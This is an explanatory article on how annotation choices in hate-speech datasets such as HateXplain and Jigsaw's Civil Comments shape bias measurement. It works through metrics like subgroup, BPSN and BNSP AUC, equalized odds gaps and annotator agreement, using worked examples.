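# Hate-speech datasets with human rationales: how annotation choices affect the measurement of bias

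## What a hate-speech dataset records and what bias means here

A hate-speech classifier is a program that judges a piece of text, usually by scoring how likely it is to be hateful or abusive. Websites use classifiers to remove comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first. Researchers build them by training a model on thousands of posts that people, called annotators, have already judged. Many annotators are crowdworkers paid by the task, and their stored judgements make up the dataset. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Jigsaw will close it after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

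The simplest datasets contain only the text and a class label. Some add a group tag, which names the social group that a post mentions or attacks, depending on the dataset. A few also add a rationale, which is the set of words in the post that an annotator highlighted as the reason for the label. Researchers can use group tags to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on posts about Muslims, for example, than on other posts. They can use rationales to check whether the classifier relies on the same words as the annotators did.

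In this literature, bias mostly means a systematic difference in how well a classifier performs on posts about different groups. The tags record which groups a post is about but don't identify its author, so finding bias against writers of African American English, for example, requires other data.

### Hateful, offensive and toxic

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), which defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Strong language that doesn't meet this definition, such as quoted rap lyrics or terms that a community uses among its own members, goes in a separate class called offensive language. Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing words from Hatebase, a list of terms that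 internet users had identified as hateful, and had at least three crowdworkers judge each one. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, about 5% were labelled hate speech and about three quarters offensive language, so a word list alone is a poor way to detect hate speech.

The line between the two classes also depended on the coders. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their coders tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but words derogatory to women as only offensive, though nothing in the definition calls for that difference.

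"Toxic" is a broader category that need not involve a group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Jigsaw, applies it to anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) sorts 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab into the three classes of 2017, calling the third "normal". For its bias tests, it merges hateful and offensive posts into a single toxic class. The toxic labels in the two datasets therefore come from different questions put to annotators. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers across the field use different and sometimes misleading names for equivalent classes.

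### One post, three annotators

Under a procedure like HateXplain's, three annotators would each choose a class label and a group tag for the invented post "The refugees next door are useless neighbours." If the majority found the post hateful or offensive, annotators would also highlight the words that justify the label.

| | Class label | Group tag | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Offensive | Refugee | "refugees", "useless" |
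| Second annotator | Offensive | Refugee | "useless" |
| Third annotator | Normal | None | none |
| Combined record | Offensive | Refugee | "useless" 1.0, "refugees" 0.5 |

The class label and the group tag each come from a majority vote of two out of three annotators. Mathew and colleagues average the highlights instead, so a word that one of two highlighters picked gets half weight. They then rescale the weights before training. The combined record labels the post offensive and doesn't preserve the third annotator's doubt.

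A single vote can change a post's label or exclude the post from the analysis. If the second annotator had chosen "hateful", the three would have each chosen a different label, and Mathew and colleagues would have left the post out of their analysis, as they did with 919 others for that reason. If the second annotator had chosen "normal", the post would have become a normal post about refugees, and a classifier that gave it a high score would be wrong instead of right.

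Majority voting helps against careless mistakes. If each annotator gets a two-way choice wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong only when at least two err, which happens about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). This gain depends on the errors being independent. If all three annotators misread the same kind of post for the same reason, the majority label will be wrong too.

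### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier marks as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic post that it misses. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) write in *Your fairness may vary* that a false negative may leave people feeling threatened or disrespected, while a false positive may amount to censorship, which is worst when it reduces the voices of minorities. When posts concern a minority group, both errors can harm its members, because false positives can remove their own harmless posts and false negatives can leave attacks on them online.

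How much harm a biased model does depends on how a site uses its scores. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, give the example of a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, people can hardly discuss gay life. On a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments might appear sooner than others, putting everyone else at a disadvantage. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias" in a model from "unfairness" in its use.

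### Measuring the difference

AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal posts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one toxic and one normal post. The classifier orders five of them correctly, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

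AUC needs no threshold, the score above which a site treats a post as toxic. This is an advantage because the choice of threshold can change a bias measurement drastically, as Borkan and colleagues point out. But AUC calculated separately for each group can miss bias altogether. Dixon and colleagues give an example with simulated comments containing the words "tall", "average" or "short", where the model scores all the "short" comments too high, whether toxic or harmless. Within each group the AUC is 0.93, since toxic comments still mostly outrank harmless ones. When the groups are pooled, it falls to 0.79, because the comparison now includes harmless "short" comments that outrank toxic comments from the other groups. Borkan and colleagues later designed their subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs to locate such misrankings between one group's posts and the rest.

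The equalized odds gap is computed from yes-or-no decisions, so it does need a threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds as the condition that, among cases with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. For toxicity, this means that groups have equal true positive rates (the share of toxic posts caught) and equal false positive rates (the share of normal posts wrongly marked as toxic). Baldini and colleagues measure how far a classifier departs from this condition by taking the larger of the differences between groups in these two rates.

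Suppose a test set has 100 posts about refugees, 40 toxic and 60 normal. The classifier marks 36 of the toxic posts and 18 of the normal ones as toxic, giving rates of 0.90 and 0.30. Among the other posts, it marks 80 of 100 toxic ones and 20 of 200 normal ones, giving rates of 0.80 and 0.10. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, and the gap is the larger of these, 0.20. Some researchers use the average, here 0.15. Neither version counts it as bias if one group attracts more toxic posts than another. Under a stricter rule, the classifier would have to mark the same share of posts in every group, and even a faultless classifier would fail whenever real toxicity differed between groups.

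Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the annotators agree with one another. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a case in which two people sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 answers are 0, two people answering at random in those proportions would also agree often. The observed disagreement is 0.40 and the expected disagreement is 0.442, so alpha is only 0.095, barely above the 0 expected by chance.

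HateXplain's alpha for class labels is 0.46, which Mathew and colleagues describe as much higher than in other hate-speech datasets. It is low by the usual standards of social science, where researchers commonly ask for 0.8 and discard data below 0.667. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since people differ over what counts as offensive. Even a high alpha would not rule out bias, because coders who all regard insults to women as milder than insults to other groups would agree closely.

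### Identity words as signs of toxicity

Work on bias in these classifiers began with the discovery that they flagged harmless text. Jigsaw's researchers trained a model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, and early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Davidson and colleagues' Twitter classifier had similarly misclassified a tweet in which a gay man praised the casting of an openly queer actor in a lead role.

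Dixon and colleagues traced the cause to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% overall. If about one training comment in ten was toxic, as in their general test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The model had few counterexamples, so treating the word as a sign of toxicity often worked. It would have learned to do this even if every label had been correct.

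To reduce this bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, to balance the identity words most over-represented in toxic comments. They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences, half toxic and half harmless, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates. The variation in false positive rates between identity words fell by about 29%, though the rates still differed. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce the variation, so the improvement came from the balancing rather than the extra text. Overall AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. These results are for small neural networks from 2017 and don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

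This kind of imbalance is hard to avoid because toxic posts are rare. Garg and colleagues estimate that no more than 3% of tweets contain harmful content, so dataset builders search for keywords and topics that are likely to appear in toxic posts. This raises the share of toxic posts, but it can also make particular words more strongly associated with toxicity in the dataset than they are in ordinary conversation.

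### Who checks the labels?

The labels in the template test were clearly correct, because the researchers wrote the sentences themselves and "I hate all" followed by the name of a group is toxic whichever group it is. The labels on real posts are annotators' judgments, which may be wrong. The rates in the equalized odds gap and the pairs compared in an AUC are both based on these labels, so both measures are calculated as if the annotators were right.

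Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume a test set with reliable labels, an assumption that "doesn't hold in all use cases". They list labellers' biases among the possible causes of a biased model, along with the make-up of the online user pool and the way researchers select comments. Hardt and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own criterion: the measurement of the outcome may itself be unreliable or biased. Borkan and colleagues respond by also testing on template sentences and by having many people rate each real comment. However, the templates avoid the problem only for very simple sentences, and extra raters reduce random errors but do little about a judgement that most raters share.

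The refugee example shows how much the measured bias can depend on the labels. The classifier wrongly marked 18 harmless posts about refugees as toxic, and the gap was 0.20. Suppose the annotators had made the same mistake and labelled those 18 posts toxic. The test set would then hold 58 toxic posts about refugees, of which the classifier catches 54, and 42 normal ones, of which it marks none. Its true positive rate would be 0.93 and its false positive rate 0. The gap would shrink to 0.13, and the classifier would appear to treat harmless posts about refugees better than other harmless posts, even though none of its decisions had changed. A classifier that reproduced every label would have a gap of 0 and an AUC of 1, however prejudiced the labels were.

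Bad labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Davidson and colleagues found a small number of hateful tweets that their coders seemed to have missed and their model had caught. A test against the coders' labels counts each of those as a false positive. It is therefore hard to predict whether bad labels will make a classifier look better or worse. Holding back part of a dataset for testing doesn't help much either. Mathew and colleagues split HateXplain 8:1:1 into training, development and test posts, all from the same annotation effort, so any leaning that its annotators shared appears in both the training and test labels.

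## Jigsaw's Civil Comments data and the metrics built on it

Template sentences have clear labels, but few people write comments like them. To test classifiers on real conversation, Jigsaw needed comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. It used comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 until it closed in December 2017. The plugin's users judged the value and civility of comments before a moderator saw them, according to Coral's *Civil Comments*. When the plugin closed, its operators left the public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw had crowdworkers label them. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes the labeled comments in sets of 1,804,874 for training and 97,320 each for validation and testing.

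Jigsaw's slides from the Data Council conference show that it phrased its definition of toxicity as a question for raters. They could answer "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* that a comment's toxicity value is the share of its raters who chose either of the two toxic answers. If three of ten raters did so, the value is 0.3. A "Hard to Say" answer therefore lowers the value as much as a "Not Toxic" answer.

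Storing the share of annotators who called a comment toxic preserves disagreement that a majority vote would erase. Researchers need two classes for bias tests, so they usually count a comment as toxic if the share is 0.5 or more. Borkan and colleagues count 8% of the comments as toxic.

The rating guidelines were looser than the definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the annotation scheme for Perspective API let raters call a comment toxic for either reason alone. Borkan and colleagues used the same guidelines for the Civil Comments data. A comment could therefore count as toxic because raters found it rude, even if none of them would have left the discussion.

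The raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, so they could not tell whether a comment such as "That's what they all deserve" was about a pay rise or a massacre. Jigsaw later took part in a study in which raters also saw the previous comment, and TensorFlow includes 9,969 comments labelled this way. According to Jigsaw's *Research*, context changed a significant subset of the labels, but giving classifiers the context did not appear to improve them.

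### Four raters or a thousand

In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) counted between 3 and 4,936 raters per comment in the training set, with exactly four for about two thirds of the comments. The shares in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Raters per comment | Comments | Share of all comments | Toxic comments in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1,185,465 | 65.7% | 0.3% |
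| 5 to 10 | 542,226 | 30.0% | 11% |
| 11 to 50 | 7,207 | 0.4% | 39% |
| 51 to 100 | 68,645 | 3.8% | 75% |
| More than 100 | 1,331 | 0.07% | 58% |

Comments with more than 50 raters make up about 4% of the dataset but 44% of its toxic comments. This would happen if Jigsaw sent a comment to more people once the first raters had called it toxic. Jigsaw's own explanation is less specific. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most comments went to 3 to 10 raters, and that Jigsaw attributed the much higher counts to its sampling and to strategies for improving accuracy.

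Jigsaw checked the toxic labels more thoroughly than the normal ones. About 70% of the normal labels come from three or four people, while nearly all the toxic labels come from at least five. If most of four annotators missed a veiled insult, the comment probably stayed in the dataset as normal.

The 0.5 cut-off is also less reliable when a comment has only a few raters. Suppose that 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, so its value should be 0.4 and its label normal. If four of them rate it independently, there is a 52% chance (1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³) that at least two will call it toxic, which is enough to reach 0.5. With 1,000 raters, the chance of reaching 0.5 is less than one in a billion. If 60% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, four raters produce the wrong label 18% of the time.

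These figures apply to comments that receive exactly four ratings, regardless of how the first raters vote. The true error rate in Jigsaw's data could be lower if early toxic votes led to more ratings. But a single vote still changes the value by 0.25 with four raters, and by only 0.001 with 1,000. Arhin and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparing the values directly. A comment with one toxic vote out of three scores 0.33, and a comment with 100 out of 1,000 scores 0.10, yet the first may not be more toxic.

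Researchers can check how much this matters for their own results. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists separate counts of toxicity raters and identity raters for each comment, so they can repeat a bias test without the comments that few people rated. Jigsaw has also released the individual judgements of its almost 9,000 raters, which researchers can use to set a different cut-off or weight some raters more than others.

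### Which comments have identity tags

Jigsaw had every comment rated for toxicity but only 448,000 tagged for identity, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. Raters answered questions such as which genders or races a comment mentioned by choosing from a list. The published data has 24 identities, covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Each tag again records the share of raters who chose it, with a usual cut-off of 0.5. Raters could recognise references that a keyword search would miss. Borkan and colleagues give the examples of "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god".

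Most comments on a news site mention none of these identities, so Jigsaw used models trained on earlier rounds of tagging to select some of the comments for raters to tag. The tagged comments are therefore not a random sample. This selection gave raters more to tag, but it probably favoured comments that mention a group in ways the models already recognised over those that use an unusual nickname or an indirect reference. If classifiers also do worse on these less familiar references, a bias test on the tagged set will make them look better than they are. The tagged set also cannot show how often people on these sites mentioned each group.

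A comment without identity tags may mention no identity, or Jigsaw may never have sent it for tagging. Vaidya and colleagues wanted identity labels for every training comment, so they trained a classifier on the 405,130 tagged comments and used its predictions as labels for the other 1.4 million.

A tag records that a comment mentions a group, whether or not it attacks that group. For example, raters would probably call the invented comment "My gay neighbour explained this to you twice, you moron" toxic and tag it as mentioning gay people, although the insult is aimed at another commenter. In a bias test, it counts as a toxic comment in the gay subgroup, alongside comments that call for violence against gay people. A classifier could do well on that subgroup by recognising words like "moron" and still miss most of the attacks on gay people.

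Many comments also mention several groups. Baldini and colleagues compared language models on this dataset and on HateXplain. In the Civil Comments test data they used, 40% of the comments tagged as mentioning men also mentioned women. This overlap makes the results for the two groups more alike, because the same comments affect both. It was one reason why Baldini and colleagues used broad categories, such as any mention of religion.

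Even basic figures vary between papers. Borkan and colleagues count 44,484 comments that mention men, 15% of them toxic, while Vaidya and colleagues count 64,544, with just under 10% toxic. Both papers count about 11,000 comments about gay and lesbian people, but the toxic share is 28% in the first and 19% in the second. Jigsaw started with about 250,000 tagged comments and added tags over time, and the papers may also have applied their cut-offs differently. Bias results on the Jigsaw data are hard to compare unless both papers state which release and cut-offs they used.

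### Three AUCs and two gaps

Dixon and colleagues proposed a single measure of bias, called pinned AUC, but the Jigsaw team later found that it gave distorted results when some groups had a higher share of toxic comments than others. Borkan and colleagues replaced it with five metrics. Each compares two of four sets of posts: toxic background posts (B⁺), normal background posts (B⁻), toxic subgroup posts (S⁺) and normal subgroup posts (S⁻). The background is every post in the test set without the group's tag.

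In the formulas below, P(X > Y) is the probability that a random post from set X scores higher than a random post from set Y, counting ties as half. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic.

The values come from a small invented test set. The toxic background posts score 0.9 and 0.7, and the normal ones 0.1 and 0.3. In the subgroup, the toxic posts score 0.95 and 0.8, and the normal ones 0.75 and 0.4. The last column gives the values after annotators relabel the subgroup post that scored 0.75 as toxic.

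| Metric | Formula | Value | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(S⁺ > S⁻) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | P(B⁺ > S⁻) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | P(S⁺ > B⁻) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive average equality gap | ½ − P(B⁺ > S⁺) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Negative average equality gap | ½ − P(B⁻ > S⁻) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The BPSN AUC compares each toxic background post with each normal subgroup post, which gives four pairs. The classifier orders three of them correctly. In the fourth, it scores a normal post about the group at 0.75 and a toxic post about something else at 0.7. The subgroup AUC is perfect because every toxic post within the group outranks every normal one.

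The average equality gaps measure whether posts about the group score higher or lower than other posts of the same class. They range from −0.5 to 0.5. A gap of 0 means no overall shift, and a value above 0 means the group's posts tend to score higher. In the example, both normal subgroup posts score above both normal background posts, so the negative gap is 0.5, the maximum. Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as the area between a curve and a diagonal line, but the formula they print for that area gives the opposite sign. The values they report follow the version in the table.

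Relabelling one post raises the BPSN AUC from 0.75 to 1.00, although the classifier and its scores are unchanged. In the Civil Comments data, one rater out of four could cause such a relabelling by answering "Toxic" instead of "Not Toxic", which would raise a comment's value from 0.25 to 0.5. If annotators instead changed the label of the subgroup post scored 0.8 to normal, the BPSN AUC would fall to 0.67. The negative gap is steadier here because even the lowest-scoring normal post about the group, at 0.4, scores higher than both normal background posts.

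Real test sets have thousands of posts, so one label matters far less. The danger there is that the raters and the classifier make the same mistake, as in the refugee example. This would make the BPSN AUC too high for exactly the group the metric is meant to protect.

### One score for all groups

Five metrics for 24 identities make 120 numbers, too many for ranking models. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and needed a single score. It used a generalized mean, also called a power mean, of each AUC over the groups:

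GMB = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p), with p = −5

Here m₁ to m_N are the values of one AUC metric for the N groups. The formula gives the ordinary mean when p = 1 and gives more weight to low values when p is negative.

Suppose that nine groups have an AUC of 0.85 and one has 0.60. The ordinary mean is 0.825. For the GMB score, 0.85 to the power of −5 is about 2.25, and 0.60 to the power of −5 is about 12.86. The mean of the ten results is 3.31, and raising it to the power of −1/5 gives 0.79. The worst group therefore has more than five times the influence of any other. Improving its AUC from 0.60 to 0.70 would raise the GMB score by about 0.038. Improving one of the other groups from 0.85 to 0.95 would raise it by only 0.005, while the ordinary mean would rise by 0.010 in both cases. (Vaidya and colleagues print the formula without the final exponent of 1/p, which would make the result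 in this example 3.31.)

More than 3,000 teams entered the contest, which used nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. The final score was the average of four numbers: the AUC on all comments and the GMB scores for the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs. Three quarters of the score thus depended on how well a model handled comments about these groups. Entrants had no specific incentive to improve performance on comments about transgender, Asian or Latino people, because those groups were not among the nine. The score also left out the average equality gaps.

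Vaidya and colleagues tested ten models on the contest's data. They trained their own model to predict a comment's identity tags along with its toxicity, and gave triple weight to non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Its GMB score for subgroup AUC was 0.941, compared with 0.933 for their best ordinary neural network. Overall AUC was 0.971 compared with 0.970, so a ranking by that metric would have hidden most of the difference.

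OpenAI's MLE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning work, still uses the contest, with the same nine identities and weights. But its grading code converts each prediction to 0 or 1, at a cut-off of 0.5, before computing the AUCs. This discards the order of scores on the same side of the cut-off and makes the result depend on a threshold, which Borkan and colleagues designed their metrics to avoid. In the worked example, the subgroup AUC would drop from 1.00 to 0.75, because the normal post scored at 0.75 and both toxic posts would all become 1.

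### Biases that leave the metrics unchanged

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven cases to test which kinds of bias each metric detects. In every case, the classifier works well on the background data, but its scores for a subgroup differ in some way.

| Case | Subgroup scores compared with background | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
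| A | Slightly higher | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | Much higher | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | Much higher, and most posts toxic | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | Much lower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| E | Toxic lower, normal higher | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F | More spread out, classes separate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G | More spread out, classes overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

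The metrics work as intended in cases B and D. The BPSN AUC falls when harmless posts about a group score much too high, and the BNSP AUC falls when toxic posts about it score much too low. Case C has the same values as case B, so a high share of toxic posts in the subgroup doesn't distort these metrics the way it distorted pinned AUC.

In case A the three AUCs are almost perfect, even though nearly every post about the group scores higher than a comparable post about something else. The AUCs are high because one threshold could still separate toxic from normal posts in both groups, but a site may not choose that threshold. A cautious site that removes anything above a low score would remove more harmless posts about this group than about others. Only the two gaps, both 0.42, show this bias. The Kaggle score left them out, so a model with this bias could have scored close to the maximum.

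None of the five metrics detects case F. Suppose two normal background posts both score 0.2, two normal subgroup posts score 0.05 and 0.35, and every toxic post scores 0.9. All the AUCs are 1, and both gaps are 0, because the subgroup's normal posts score below the background's as often as above them. But a site that removes posts scoring above 0.3 would remove half of the normal subgroup posts and none of the normal background posts. Borkan and colleagues say that whether this is a problem depends on the use, and that anyone who considers it a problem needs more sensitive metrics.

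The equalized odds gap would reveal the bias in cases A and F, as long as the researcher tested the threshold the site uses. It is therefore a useful addition to the AUCs for a site with a fixed threshold.

### Two versions of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service. Its customers included the New York Times, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw audited the raters' labels for accuracy before releasing the first model, and the model did well on the test data. Users then discovered its false positives on identity words.

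Borkan and colleagues compared that first model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, the latest version in 2019. Jigsaw had trained the newer model with extra harmless text, as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The 0.43 is worse than chance, meaning that the older model scored a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUCs had been at least 0.98 from the start, so testing only within each group would have revealed almost no problem.

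The gaps show that the newer model was still biased. For "gay", the negative gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than about 97% of other harmless sentences. For "black", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.99 to a perfect 1.00, but the negative gap grew from 0.26 to 0.32. This is an example of case A in a real product, because the AUCs showed no remaining bias on the word even though harmless sentences containing it scored higher relative to others than before.

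On the Civil Comments data, both models did worse than on the templates, and their results varied more between groups. They again tended to score harmless comments about some groups too high, especially comments mentioning Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people. The bias was smallest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people. TOXICITY@6 was better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the extra text. It was no better for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Little changed on the full set, which consists mostly of longer comments.

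The two tests agree on which groups fared worst, which is good evidence that the bias is real because the template labels are beyond dispute. The size of the bias on real comments is less certain. Some of the apparent errors may be comments that four raters misjudged or that people reasonably disagree about. The model may also have scored less text than the raters read. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of its input, an undocumented limit. If this limit already applied in 2019, an insult at the end of a long comment could have led raters to label it toxic without affecting its score.

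These labels are also limited as a test of Perspective, because Jigsaw wrote the rating guidelines for both the labels and the classifier's training data. As Hartmann and colleagues argue about such tests in general, good results show only that the model follows Jigsaw's annotation scheme. Outsiders can't trace the remaining bias to its source either, because Jigsaw did not document who annotated Perspective's training data. Jigsaw did study rater identity elsewhere. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues formed separate pools of raters based on how the raters described their own identity.

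### What will remain after 2026

Perspective API is still running in December 2026, but it stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas in February. Its notice attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

After the Perspective API closes, nobody outside Google will be able to rescore comments, so researchers will be unable to repeat or extend Borkan and colleagues' comparison. Results were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users select a version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text fragments, with a later version of the API, and the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets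 as a record, and have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the annotation guidelines.

The Civil Comments data doesn't depend on the service. Its CC0 licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, and both Kaggle and TensorFlow host copies. Since the contest, TensorFlow's version has gained a set of 10,621 comments in which annotators marked the toxic passages. The passages that a majority marked were kept, and they serve as a form of rationale. Another addition labels covert offensiveness, such as sarcasm and microaggressions, but its description has carried a warning about data quality since June 2022.

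Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API, was also trained on this dataset, along with those from Jigsaw's two other Kaggle contests. Anyone who switches to it will therefore still be using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

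## HateXplain's class labels and group tags

HateXplain is about a hundredth the size of Jigsaw's dataset, but three annotators labelled each post with a class and the groups concerned. Its difficulties come from how Mathew and colleagues found the posts, ambiguity in what the group tags mean, and the small number of posts about some groups.

### Finding the posts

The posts come from Twitter and Gab. According to *What is Gab?* (2018), Gab presented itself as a censorship-free platform and welcomed people whom Twitter had banned or suspended. About 5.4% of its posts contained hate words, 2.4 times the rate on Twitter.

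Mathew and colleagues merged three earlier lists of words associated with hate speech and used the combined list to select posts. The tweets come from a random 1% sample of Twitter between January 2019 and June 2020. The Gab posts come from a collection that some of the same researchers had published in 2019. Mathew and colleagues removed reposts and duplicates. They also removed posts with links, pictures or videos, because annotators might have needed that material to understand the post. They kept emojis and replaced usernames with a placeholder.

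The researchers used the word list to select normal posts as well as toxic ones. A normal post in HateXplain is therefore a harmless use of a word they already associated with hate, rather than a random piece of conversation. Some of those words must be ordinary, since Hugging Face's copy of the dataset includes a tweet that calls safe workplaces a must for all women and contains no insult. This selection makes the test demanding, because a classifier can't succeed just by spotting listed words. But error rates on these posts don't show how often a classifier would wrongly flag everyday posts on either site.

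### Three votes and three classes

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Mathew and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%. In a pilot, 621 workers each judged 20 posts, and the researchers kept the 253 who classified them accurately. Accuracy here can only mean agreement with answers the researchers already considered right. The pilot probably removed careless workers, but it may also have removed some careful ones who disagreed with the researchers about which posts were offensive and which were normal.

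The main task went out in batches of about 200 posts, with three workers per post. That makes 60,444 judgements, or about 240 per worker on average. The majority vote produced these class labels:

| Class label | Twitter | Gab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 708 (8%) | 5,227 (47%) | 5,935 |
| Offensive | 2,328 (26%) | 3,152 (28%) | 5,480 |
| Normal | 5,770 (64%) | 2,044 (18%) | 7,814 |
| Undecided | 249 (3%) | 670 (6%) | 919 |
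| All posts | 9,055 | 11,093 | 20,148 |

Mathew and colleagues dropped the 919 undecided posts, which three workers had each put in a different class. This makes sense for a test with three classes, since no class has a majority, but less sense for a bias test that counts both hateful and offensive posts as toxic. For each of these posts, one worker chose "hateful" and another "offensive", so two out of three considered it toxic. If the researchers had merged the two classes before counting votes, all 919 posts would have entered the bias test as toxic.

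Counting the undecided posts as toxic would have raised the number of toxic posts from 11,415 to 12,334. One of the three workers who labelled each of these missing posts (7% of the larger total) found it harmless, so they are probably harder than average to classify. Leaving them out is likely to make classifiers look better than they are, especially for groups that people discuss mainly on Gab, where undecided posts were twice as common.

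### How the platform becomes a clue

The table also shows that, without the undecided posts, 80% of the Gab posts are toxic but only 34% of the tweets. A rule that ignored the text and labeled every Gab post "hateful" and every tweet "normal" would be right about 10,997 of the 19,229 remaining posts, or 57%. The weakest neural network that Mathew and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 59.5% on the test posts, and BERT, a Google language model that they trained further on HateXplain, had 69.0%. With only two classes, toxic and normal, a rule that labeled every Gab post "toxic" and every tweet "normal" would be right about 74% of the remaining posts.

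A classifier receives only the text of a post, but the text often reveals the platform. One Gab post in Hugging Face's copy ends with "gabfam gab", evidently hashtags that have lost their symbols. Dates may also help distinguish the platforms, because tweets from 2020 can mention events that happened after the researchers published the Gab collection. A classifier can thus improve its score by learning to recognize Gab posts.

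The platforms also differ in which groups users attack. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) reports that hateful users on Gab tended to write about Black people, Muslims, Jews and politics. *Characterizing (Un)moderated Textual Data in Social Systems* (2021) reports that one vulgar word for women appeared in more than 45% of hate posts on Twitter but only about 22% of those on Gab. *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (2021) suggests that Twitter users also more often use offensive words without hateful intent.

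HateXplain's labels fit this pattern. The three groups most often targeted in its hateful posts are Black people, Muslims and Jews. In its offensive posts, they are women, Black people and gay people. A toxic post about Jews in this dataset is therefore probably from Gab and labeled "hateful", while one about women is more likely to be from Twitter and labeled "offensive".

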